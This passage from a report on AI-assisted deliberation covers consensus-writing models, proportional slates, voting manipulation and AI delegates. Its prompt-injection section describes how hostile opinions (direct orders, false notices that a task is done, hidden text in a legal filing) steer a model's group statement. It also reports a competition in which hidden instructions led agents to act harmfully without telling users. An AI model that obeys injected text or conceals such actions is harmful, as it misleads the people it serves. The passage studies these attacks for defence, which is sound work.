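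The members' own opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that this happened because members had read more statements on the majority's side.

### The test with a representative sample

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site. To check the results on a more representative sample, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Approval of the statements was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again.

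Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five of the nine questions they did:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
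| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. A minority position on asylum became a narrow majority one, so it matters a great deal whether people were responding to each other's reasons or to the way a model had phrased them. The researchers checked whether groups tended to move towards the positions that the model's statements favoured. They found a weak link that was not statistically significant, which makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Every group used the machine, so there is also no way to know how opinions would have changed without it.

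Participants in the exercise did not hear from experts, as members of a real citizens' assembly normally do. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all five members believe the same false figure about asylum claims, that figure may well end up in their statement.

### Groups of a thousand

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five. Low and colleagues reuse the design in Habermolt, where AI delegates supply the opinions. Newer models can process a thousand opinions at once, but in 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that seeking approval from very large groups could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions was accurate.

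One proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI system would write a statement of the common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is much easier than tracing one paragraph back to a thousand opinions.

Layers could also filter out a minority's views. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents oppose a plan and the organisers spread them evenly, three to each table of ten. If each table's statement leans towards its other seven members, all the statements in the next round will lean the same way and none will represent the 300. Passing each table's main objection upwards along with its statement would reduce this risk.

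### A slate instead of a single statement

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by asking for several statements that disagree with each other. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this in *Generative Social Choice*. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. In generative social choice, a language model writes the options, and researchers study what a voting procedure can still guarantee.

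Their goal is a slate, a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should speak for 20 people. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes a statement designed to make the 20th-highest rating as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it a lot.
2. The model predicts how each person would rate the statement, and the software matches it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
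3. The software sets those 20 people aside and repeats the first two steps with everyone else, until there are five statements.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate has what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate another statement, written or unwritten, at or above some level while each rates their own matched statement below it.

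Suppose such a group existed, and all its members would rate some missing statement "excellent". Just before the software matched the first member, the whole group was unmatched, so a statement that 20 people would rate "excellent" was available. The model must then have written one at least as good, and the software matched it to 20 people, including that first member, who would all rate it "excellent" or better. The first member therefore would not rate the missing statement above the one they were matched to.

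The guarantee is proportional, so it does nothing for a group of 15, however strongly its members feel. It can also produce a very different result from the Habermas Machine's. In the voting-age example, a slate of two could consist of A and C. This would give four of the five members their first choice but leave out B, the compromise that won the single-statement election. A council would learn more about where residents stand from A and C, but it might prefer B if it has to pass a rule this month.

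### Testing the slates

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, carry out the procedure. Three of the five statements it produced supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

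That figure is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the match that gave the highest average rating. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements in a single step, came close, with 78 people feeling as well represented. The full procedure did somewhat better on the guarantee. The largest group that could find a better statement in the other slate had five members, compared with nine for the simple method. A group needed 20 members to break the guarantee, so both slates passed, but they were tested only against the few alternatives that people had rated.

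The proof assumes a perfect model, but GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It had a lot of information to work with, because each person had answered several open questions and rated four other statements. Nobody can directly check whether the model writes the best possible statement, because that would require comparing its statement with every other possible one.

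Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove in a sequel, also titled *Generative Social Choice*, that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes mistakes. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate, so a group's share is measured in words instead of statements.

Suppose the limit is 100 words for 100 people, which entitles 20 people to a 20-word statement. Suppose also that the model's statements win only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, and that its predicted ratings are never off by more than one point. The guarantee then covers only groups of 25 or more (20 / 0.8), and only when they would rate a missing statement more than two points above their own.

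The guarantee requires the error limit to hold for every person and every statement, which an average error of 0.93 points doesn't establish. On a seven-point scale, if a prediction can be wrong by three points, the protected gap grows to six points, which is the whole scale, and the guarantee is meaningless. In simulations with random errors, the slates were far more representative than this worst case. But a model's errors may fall mostly on the same people, as with predicted votes on Polis, and such errors are harder to handle than random ones.

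Boehmer and colleagues also tested a working version on drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in a Polis conversation in Bowling Green. It scored better than simpler methods on all four datasets, but the scores came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the texts. The researchers used separate, more elaborate instructions for the scoring so that the system would not be evaluated against its own predictions. The system's predictions and those used for scoring were only weakly correlated, although both were meant to estimate the same people's opinions. At least one set must have been poor, so these results are much weaker evidence than the abortion survey.

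For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't depend on the model. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements showed that it had left out a large enough group. This tests the slate against a limited list of alternatives, but it uses real ratings instead of predicted ones.

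### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics object to the Habermas Machine's purpose. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about inclusion. According to Zaghouani, Volpe points out that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for a certain kind of discourse and does not say that people should organise deliberation to produce it.

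Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticizes the design in more detail, arguing that it overvalues agreement, keeps each participant in a private exchange with a machine, and limits participants to writing and rating opinions. Participants did not choose the questions either. A language model wrote 10,000 candidates from 175 examples, and the researchers removed the ones likely to provoke offensive comments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to citizens' assemblies and the European Union in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating political problems as technical ones.

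In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean shared belief. They take the term from linguistics, where it covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation. A group statement could list where members agree and disagree, which would set the agenda for the next discussion. They also describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can criticise, revise or reject.

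The reply is convincing about what such a system could do, but less so about the system tested. In the experiments, members ranked the statements by how far they agreed with them, and gave approval ratings by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" The reward model learned from the rankings, so a statement that described a disagreement accurately could win only if people agreed with it more than with a softer one. The critics are therefore right that this version optimises for agreement. Organisers could change that without a new design by asking people to rank statements by how well each describes the group's differences, and training the reward model on those rankings.

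The critics have less evidence of harm. Participants almost never reported feeling pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Writing in private also protects people who would keep quiet in front of their neighbours. But participants lose the chance to question each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should strengthen the relationships between participants. Neither side has good evidence on how much that loss matters. An experiment could assign some groups to the machine and others to a moderated conversation, then ask everyone a month later to give the best reason for the view they oppose.

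Zaghouani proposes a compromise in which every draft must include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflict of values that remains unresolved. Software would then choose among the drafts by a weighted score that rewards approval and coverage of different views and penalizes omitting important criticisms. Someone would have to set the weights, within limits that Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on before the discussion starts. Nobody has yet shown that groups would accept the resulting statements as readily as statements that smooth over disagreement.

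## Manipulating an AI that writes the consensus

Zaghouani also wants AI-supported deliberation to withstand manipulation, including prompt injection, which is text submitted as ordinary input that a language model treats as an instruction. An AI mediator is vulnerable to this because it has to read free text from any participant. Participants can also try to sway a statement by exaggerating their views. A good voting rule limits exaggeration but does much less against prompt injection.

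### Exaggerating a view

Suppose the five people in the voting-age example score the three statements from 0 to 10 instead of ranking them, and the statement with the highest total wins.

| Members | A: vote at 16 | B: local elections first | C: keep 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who prefer A | 8 each | 6 each | 2 each |
| Two who prefer C | 2 each | 6 each | 8 each |
| One who prefers B | 5 | 8 | 4 |
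| Total | 25 | 32 | 24 |

B wins if everyone is honest. But if one member who prefers A reports 10, 0 and 0, A wins by 27 to 26. Tessler and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to combine rankings instead, as the Habermas Machine does. People can still lie about their rankings. If both members who prefer A rank B last, C beats B by 4 to 1, and the Schulze method produces a tie between A and C. The two members have stopped B, the compromise, from winning, but the tie-break may select C, the statement they like least. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result showing that no ordinary ranking rule entirely prevents strategic voting.

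Some voting rules are much harder to exploit than others. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote insincerely in elections with 5 to 21 voters, giving them only partial information about how the others would vote. The networks easily exploited the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Of the eight rules tested, the two hardest to exploit were Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats every other one head to head. This is encouraging for the Habermas Machine, because it uses the Schulze method, which is also a Condorcet method, and its group members know very little about each other's rankings.

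However, this protection covers only the votes. The Habermas Machine also uses people's written opinions to draft statements and predict how members will rank them, so a member who claims to find any compromise unacceptable could affect both. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats opinions as sincere, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for adversarial testing to find which strategies work.

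### When a contribution acts as an instruction

A mediator's model receives the organiser's instructions and the participants' opinions as one long text, so it may follow instructions that a participant writes into an opinion. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness to an older one in databases, where attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Training and markers around the opinions can make the model less likely to follow participants' instructions, but David C thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed.

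Operators can restrict access to a model's settings and training data. But Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that operators can't keep participants away from the text box, because deliberation depends on what people write there.

A successful prompt injection can change how the model treats everyone's views, while exaggeration misleads it about only one person's. If the injected text has affected all the drafts, ranking offers little protection because members can choose only among those drafts. A mediator is also harder to protect than an email assistant. Participants' opinions are supposed to influence a group statement, so manipulation is harder to recognize than when a stranger's email makes an assistant delete a file.

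In August 2026, Koebler reported a real attempt to manipulate an AI through a legal filing, in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*. Techdirt explains that a filing can contain text in the same colour as the page, which a judge won't see but a summarising tool will read. When lawyers tested such tricks, some models noticed them and others did not. An online platform can easily remove formatting to make hidden text visible, but that doesn't help if no other person reads the opinions. In the Habermas Machine experiments, members wrote privately, so even an unhidden attack would have been visible only to the software and its operators.

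Public bodies already use models to read what citizens send them. *Consult*, a record from Britain's technology department (DSIT), describes a tool that automates the first round of analysing consultation responses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano raise concerns about indirect prompt injection in assistants that summarise and check documents for local governments.

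### One hostile opinion in a group

Gudiño and colleagues tested injection using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The fullest version of their study is a chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which covers seven models instead of three. They used 62 yes-or-no policy questions, each with opinions from three to six people. They replaced one opinion with a hostile text and asked a model to write the group's consensus. They didn't test the Habermas Machine itself, and nobody voted on the consensus statements.

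Each hostile text was either an instruction for the model to drop its task or a false notice that the task was finished, with a new task attached. Some were for the policy and others against it. The five styles were direct orders, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, false authority and invented statistics.

Another model labelled each statement as agreement, disagreement or ambiguous. The misalignment rate is the share of cases in which the label changed after the attack. The researchers kept only the 35,521 pairs of statements in which the original statement matched the majority view, so that a model's ordinary mistakes would not be counted as effects of the attack.

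| Statement without an attack | Moved to agreement by a supportive attack | Moved to disagreement by a critical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement | 58% | n/a |
| Agreement | n/a | 35.3% |

Ambiguous statements, which mostly come from evenly divided groups, were the most vulnerable to manipulation in all seven models. Deliberation is most useful on the questions that divide groups this way. Part of the effect may simply come from the hostile text replacing a real opinion, since losing one opinion can tip a group that was split two against two. A control in which the same member wrote a forceful but ordinary opinion would show how much the instruction added.

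Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most results. Emotional appeals and invented statistics changed fewer, which suggests that the models were following instructions more than they were being persuaded. In the version with three models, Gudiño and colleagues also found lower resistance on education and environmental questions than on tax and public spending.

The effects were also politically uneven. The researchers compared each question with the 2024 manifestos of British and Northern Irish parties, which had no part in the deliberations, to see which parties would gain from a changed result. In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, succeeded more often than those that favoured left-wing parties, such as the Scottish National Party and the Greens. Because the parties take different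 positions on different questions, the gap could come from the mix of questions as well as from a political leaning in the models. Either way, an organiser can't assume that attacks from opposite sides will cancel out.

### A defence in three layers

Gudiño-Rosero tested a defence on one of the seven models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, adding one layer at a time.

| Defence | What the new layer does | Misalignment rate |
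|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.9% |
| Detection | A second model finds hostile texts and replaces them with a note that an opinion was deleted | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | Software turns each opinion into a stance and a short list of reasons | 41.6% |
| All three layers | Training rewards the model for listing each person's stance and working out the majority before it writes | 20.2% |

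The detector caught 99.3% of the hostile texts and wrongly flagged none of the real opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell by only about ten points, to 47.7%. Undetected attacks can explain less than one point of that, so in nearly all the misaligned cases the model got the result wrong without seeing an attack. The researchers had recalculated the majority without the deleted opinion, and the model often failed to match it. The likely reason is that small models are bad at counting stances, as Gudiño-Rosero notes.

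The drop from 57.9% to 20.2% therefore comes largely from better counting, which suggests that some of the original 57.9% was due to miscounting. The better evidence that attacks steer the models is that ambiguous statements moved towards agreement under supportive attacks and towards disagreement under critical ones.

Other defences helped less. Training the model with recent computer security methods for resisting injections left the rate at 46% to 47%. Giving an untrained model a calculator to tally the stances lowered the rate to 29.6%, which again suggests that counting is a large part of the problem.

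The full defence changed about 15% of results when there was no attack. If every change is an error, the defence does more harm than good unless more than about 28 in 100 groups are attacked. If 10 in 100 are attacked, about 6 results would be wrong without the defence and 15 or 16 would be wrong with it (about 2 in attacked groups and 13 or 14 in the others). This calculation treats all errors alike, which somewhat understates the defence's value. In the earlier version of the study, Gudiño and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in groups with a clear majority made the statement ambiguous rather than reversing it.

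In that version, the unwanted changes were concentrated in groups that leaned moderately against a proposal, such as three people against and one in favour. The defence changed more than half of these groups' results even with no attack present. Evenly divided groups also remained difficult, because the model still tended to turn an ambiguous result into a clear one.

The detector would probably not keep its near-perfect score against determined attackers. The researchers wrote 40 hostile texts in advance, used half for training and half for testing, and did not adapt any of them to the defence. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and design texts to get past it. The tests also left out attacks that look like computer code and make no sense to a human reader.

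Using majority rule as the standard is another limitation. An attack that removed the minority's best argument would not count as a success if the statement still took the same side. The trained model could also score well by stating the majority's position and ignoring everyone else's reasons. A mediator is meant to do more than identify the majority, which a simple vote can already do.

### Stronger models and live platforms

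The tested models are small, and most are old as of late 2026. A current leading model would almost certainly do better, partly because it can count five opinions correctly, but tests in other settings suggest that it would still be vulnerable to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models, including leading ones of the time. The 464 participants hid instructions in material that an agent had to read, such as emails, web pages and code. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

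These rates can't be compared directly with the misalignment rates, because the tasks were different and the participants could keep trying. A rate of 0.5% means one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker who can rehearse on the same model needs to succeed only once. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The competition's scenarios involve stolen data, damaged systems and unwanted payments, which are much easier to recognise as failures than a slanted group statement would be.

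There appear to be no published tests of attacks on a leading model working as a mediator, or on a live deliberation platform. Low and colleagues did not test Habermolt against hostile input. Its agents can read every opinion in a deliberation before they write or rank statements, so a single hostile opinion could reach many people's agents.

### Limiting the damage

David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can achieve. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Ordinary software with fixed rules is more reliable, so a mediator's model should have no power to change votes, delete contributions or publish its own statement.

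Ordinary software with fixed rules could also count opinions. If participants marked whether they were for, against or unsure when they submitted their opinions, no hostile text could alter the total. The platform could then send any statement that contradicted the tally to a person for review. This would particularly protect evenly divided groups, because the tally would show the division. The tally wouldn't show whether the statement had left out an argument, so the organiser would still need to publish the opinions, anonymously if necessary, and let people compare them with the statement.

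Gudiño-Rosero suggests that working in layers, as in the proposal for a hundred tables of ten, would also limit the damage from an attack on one table, because the other 99 statements would be safe at first. But if the affected table's statement repeated the hostile instruction, the model at the next level would treat the instruction as that table's agreed view. People at each table should therefore approve their statement before it moves up.

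Having people approve the AI's statement works best against crude attacks. Five people who all oppose a policy will notice a statement in favour of it. In an evenly divided group whose members write privately, nobody knows what the others think, so a statement that leans one way may look like an honest summary. Showing members the tally of their views next to the statement would let them check.

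## Agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

A tally of members' views helps them check a group statement only if it records their actual views. An AI delegate makes this harder to guarantee because it writes an identified person's opinion and may also rank the statements for them. That person can correct a mistake only if they notice it.

### What makes a delegate faithful

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a delegate by the outcome of the group's discussion. A delegate is faithful if the group reaches a result that is worth as much to its members, on average, as the one they would have reached if the person had taken part. They measure the difference in average value under every procedure they are considering and use the largest. They argue that testing whether the delegate writes what the person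 would have written is both too strict and too lenient, because a delegate can word a point differently without doing any harm, while a small error in one message can grow as the discussion continues.

In the voting-age example, the member who prefers statement B (try it in local elections first) ranks A second and C third. If a delegate misstated that member's views by swapping A and C, B would still win under the Schulze method. Under the ranked-choice rule, where B drops out first, the same swap would make C win instead of A. It therefore makes sense to look at the worst case across procedures.

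The outcome test is weak in large groups because one delegate among a thousand rarely changes the result, so an agent that wrote nonsense could pass. The test is more informative if agents replace many people at once.

Jarrett and colleagues tried both versions on records from the Habermas Machine experiments, covering 2,290 people. They trained two language models to write the critique each participant would have written of the first group statement. All the other contributions came from the participants. The mediator then revised the statement using the machine-written critiques, and another model estimated how far each participant would have agreed with the result. Estimated agreement fell substantially with untrained models but little or not at all with trained ones, even when the trained models wrote every critique in the group. When they replaced only one critique, an AI judge found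 little difference between good and bad delegates, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques.

One participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model generated a comment with the same concern, while the smaller one generated a plausible comment agreeing with the draft and praising its nuance, which did not reflect that person's concern. Nobody asked the participants whether they accepted either model's comment. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the most solid test. They intended their delegates for simulations that help improve a procedure, not as substitutes for people.

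### Predicting single choices

Earlier work took on the easier task of predicting what someone would choose. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website had chosen between two policies at a time, from a list of 67 taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis includes the study, reports 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political orientation.

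The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. But all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without one.

The predictions were more useful for estimating the whole group's preferences. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular each policy was. Adding predicted choices for about a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to roughly 75%. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a model that gets one choice in four wrong may still help a pollster, though it would represent any one person poorly. The models predicted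 people's votes without data on any of their choices, and those people had no chance to correct the predictions, so these agents are closer to simulated participants than to delegates.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt gives people that chance. Low and colleagues describe how an agent takes part:

1. The agent interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a memory, which is a plain text document that the user can edit.
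2. At set intervals, the agent joins the open deliberations for which it judges its memory sufficient. A user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then holds an interview on that topic first.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions tell it to state a clear position at once, avoid hedging, and admit when the memory gives no clear view.
4. It can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group if it thinks an important position is missing.
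5. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
6. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it the next time they run.
7. Each week, the platform emails users about the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

Starting a new statement in the middle of each ranking can favour it in a divided group, although Low and colleagues call this position unbiased. Suppose a new statement D enters the voting-age example in second place in all five rankings. It beats A by 3 to 2, B by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2, so it wins before any agent has assessed it. The advantage shrinks as the list gets longer. A platform could avoid it by not counting new statements until enough agents have ranked them.

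### Opinions that resemble each other

If agents represent their users well, their opinions should differ about as much as their users' views do. Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same deliberation using cosine similarity, on which higher scores mean more alike:

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 0.745 | 766 |
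| From an agent that the user ran outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial memories. Agents with more text about their users in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

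The comparison with interviews is only suggestive, because it rests on 33 opinions. Users who complete an interview on a topic probably have stronger and more distinctive views about it than users whose agents joined while they were away. Some of the similarity may come from the instructions, which give every agent the same format. An interview can also make opinions more varied without making them more accurate. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

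A likely explanation for the similarity is that an agent falls back on the model's own default view when it knows too little about its user. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this mathematically:

delegate's expected position = w × person's view + (1 − w) × model's default

The weight w on the person's own view is 0 if they have told the agent nothing, and approaches 1 as they tell it more. Suppose views run from 0 to 10 and the model's default is 5. To keep the delegate within half a point of their own view, a person at 6 needs a weight of at least 0.5, while a person at 9 needs at least 0.875. People with unusual views therefore have to tell the agent more to be represented equally well.

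The effect on a group depends on its members' opinions. With a weight of 0.6, delegates for people at 9 and 1 would take positions of 7.4 and 2.6. These average 5, the same result the two people would have reached themselves. Delegates for people at 9 and 8 would average 7.1 instead of 8.5. Agents' errors tend to cancel out in an evenly divided group, but they pull a group that leans one way towards the model's default. Chen and colleagues also find that people who lean the same way have an incentive to let each other do the explaining, whereas opponents compete to inform their agents. Their model has only two people and one dimension of opinion, so it explains the drift better than it predicts its size.

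### Agreeable statements and usable ones

Low and colleagues worried that agents would write statements to win the ranking and neglect what their users thought. They compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each user's profile and opinion. They then decided whether a method's statement represented that user better than a baseline statement that a language model had written in one step. The judges also rated how usable each statement was for a policymaker, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

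| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Usability (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents write and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, baseline instructions | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Of the ten methods, Habermolt produced the most representative statements, so the results did not support the fear about writing to win. But the statements were vague. A score of 2 means a statement names a kind of action without saying who should do it or how anyone would enforce it. Low and colleagues conclude that a single statement can't be both highly representative and highly usable, because each specific detail gives somebody a reason to object.

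It is less clear how much representativeness a designer has to give up to get a specific statement, because the judges disagreed. According to the OpenAI judge, asking for specifics made a statement much less representative. According to the Anthropic judge, it lowered representativeness by only six percentage points compared with Habermolt's method and made the statement almost twice as usable. Ten deliberations with no human judges are not enough to tell which judge is closer to what the users would say. Asking users to rate a vague and a specific statement side by side would be an inexpensive way to find out.

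### Corrections that rarely come

Habermolt addresses misrepresentation by letting users change anything their agents do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had revised one. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check on an agent when the outcome will not affect them, though the other 83 may have been satisfied. Low and Duys conclude that getting users to come back is at least as hard as representing them accurately.

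Users made few corrections. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what to fix. Some users toned down an overstatement, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The overstatements may well come from Habermolt's instructions, which forbid hedging. Other users added a position that the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all.

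The user gave up in three of the 12 exchanges. In one, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion the user wanted removed. About half of the corrections followed an email that drew attention to risky actions, so users would probably have made fewer without prompting.

A successful correction can update the agent's memory and so improve its future opinions, but any similar mistakes in past deliberations stay there until the user finds each one. This takes more work if the agent has been more active. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user, and breaking the memory into separate entries so that users can trace which entry led to which opinion.

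### Which agents get their way

Even an agent that understands its user perfectly may represent them badly if other agents argue more effectively. Anthis and colleagues studied this with invented personas. They first had agents write rules for governing groups of AI agents, but all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. To create lasting disagreement, they instead had five agents divide an entire budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data. After each round of messages, another model revised the group's budget.

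The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget was to the one its persona wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a persona wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 deliberations, agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific percentages. Speaking later in each round also increased their influence. Asking for exaggerated percentages worked less well than asking for the true ones, and it made no difference whether agents argued analytically or emotionally. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with three other models in between.

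Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 more deliberations, using only models from Google's Gemini family, and found these effects:

| Change | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| Asking for the persona's true percentages | 2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | 2.12 |
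| Speaking one place later | 0.44 |
| Strongest Gemini model instead of the weakest | 1.28 |

These effects are substantial relative to that of having an agent at all, which was 6.2 points. A persona's own budget was on average 75.0% similar to the final budget when its agent took part, and 68.8% similar to other groups' final budgets on the same topic. Going from 5 to 100 words per message would add about 3.4 points, going from the most to the least cooperative setting about 3.1, and asking for specific percentages 2.45. If these effects add up, a person who gives the right instructions would gain almost nine points over someone who gives the opposite ones, more than the average gain from being represented.

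Some of this may be fair, since people with detailed and firm opinions have more to say. But anyone who learns about the instructions can use them, and if everyone did, discussions would get longer and agents would compromise less, without anybody gaining much. Organisers can remove some of the advantages by capping the length of messages, changing the speaking order each round, and asking every user for percentages. They should also test the model that writes the budget, because the same model wrote every budget, and the advantage of long messages may partly reflect how that model processes a discussion.

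### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, on different topics:

- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing invented personas.
- With an agent representative, the person answered three questions, and an agent then argued for them in a similar discussion.
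- With a single AI, the person answered three questions, and a model then wrote the budget alone, using their answers and those of four invented personas.

Anthis and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 with direct discussion, 6.9 with the agent representative and 6.1 with the single AI. They reported that the representative closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants did not rate direct discussion as significantly fairer than being represented.

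The 68% figure corresponds to a questionnaire that people completed after each process. Other measures were less favourable to the agents. The representative closed a little over half of the gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40% of it in ratings that people gave during a process. All the measures ranked the three processes in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentage.

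Most people thought their agents had represented them accurately. How accurate they thought their agent was explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion, so more accurate agents might not change that preference. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative were more in favour of being represented by one. Stubborn agents also had more influence in the simulations, so users have two reasons to ask for one.

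However, nobody in the experiment talked to another person. In the direct discussions, participants talked with four chatbots, and some found it difficult to keep up. When asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but they had to imagine the human discussion. An experiment that included a human discussion would be a much better test of what people give up by sending an agent.

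### Reach and what it costs

The best argument for delegates is that most people are absent from most decisions that affect them. Low and Duys mention tenants whose building committee is considering a rent increase. A tenant who works evenings can't attend, and an agent that gets their view roughly right is better than no representation. Chen and colleagues' model supports this. In the model, sending delegates never brings the group's decision closer to its members' combined preferences than taking part directly, but it can still leave the group better off if the time people save outweighs both the effort of briefing the agents and the harm from a less representative decision. The case for delegates is therefore strongest for decisions that would take a person many hours to follow, and weakest for a quick vote they could cast themselves.

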